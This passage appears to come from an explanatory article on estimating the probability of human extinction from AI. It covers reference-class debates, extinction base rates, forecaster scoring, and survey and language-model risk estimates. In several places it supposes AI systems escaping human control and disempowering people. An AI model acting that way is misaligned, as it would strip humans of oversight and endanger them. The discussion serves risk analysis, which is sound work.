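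Yudkowsky accepted that past cases can be excellent evidence. Students who expect to finish an essay ten days early usually finish about one day early, and asking when they finished their last few essays gives a better forecast than asking about their plans. This works because there are many past essays, and the next one is as similar to them as they are to one another. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing balls from one barrel. He thought AI does not come from the same barrel as farming or the origin of life, so it is better to reason about causes and accept vaguer predictions. Hanson replied that he had never wanted to end the discussion with a base rate, and that theories about causes can also use poorly tested ideas.

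*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents two opposite base rates for extinction. None of the about one hundred major inventions since farming has killed everyone, so the base rate is about 0 percent. But each time a more intelligent human species arose from an older one, the older one disappeared, so the base rate is about 100 percent. The second argument counts ancestors that evolved into their successors as victims, which Freitas-Groff does not do. The first has a different weakness, because nobody would be around to count an invention that had killed everyone.

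Freitas-Groff answers that past cases should start a discussion rather than settle it. He says some classes are more plausible than others, and listing many of them shows which ones a forecaster must rely on to reach a very high or very low number. In his own list, only the megafauna that humans wiped out imply a mid-to-high double-digit percentage chance of extinction. This is a good reply, because a forecaster who gives 60 percent must now either explain why those animals deserve nearly all the weight or offer another kind of evidence. But the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is still not a reliable boundary, because adding or dropping a class would move its ends.

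In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this method as a basis for public policy. They accept that no reference class is perfect, but argue that animal extinctions provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build a superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it. They are right about the first question, but on the second, extinctions are at least weak evidence about what can happen to the less capable side once it has lost control.

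They also show why a forecaster's good track record would not be enough to determine whether 0.03 percent or 1 percent is the better estimate of extinction risk. If one forecaster always gave the true probability of an event, and another did the same but never went below 1 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under a standard scoring rule to be reasonably sure which was better.

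Steinhardt also uses the same history in a way that avoids much of this trouble. He asks what past catastrophes had in common, rather than which group humans belong to. Apart from large natural events, the causes were new organisms that copied themselves and adapted well, or coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power. AI systems can be copied and can learn to coordinate, so he thinks they deserve more concern than most new technologies. This approach gives no percentage, but it identifies features of AI that people can study and limit.

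### Estimates since 2023

Nobody appears to have repeated the species calculation on this scale in 2025 or 2026. More recent estimates rely mostly on human or machine judgement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. That is close to Freitas-Groff's higher average, but it covers a longer period and includes disasters with some survivors.

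Other surveys combine extinction with loss of control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. The audience at the Harvard event, who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before the discussion began. These figures don't separate extinction from other outcomes, so a speaker can't quote them as the chance that everyone dies.

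In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported 241 language models' answers to a similar combined question. Language models learn from human writing, including the surveys, the gorilla comparison and the arguments about both, so their 10 percent estimate is not independent of the human estimates.
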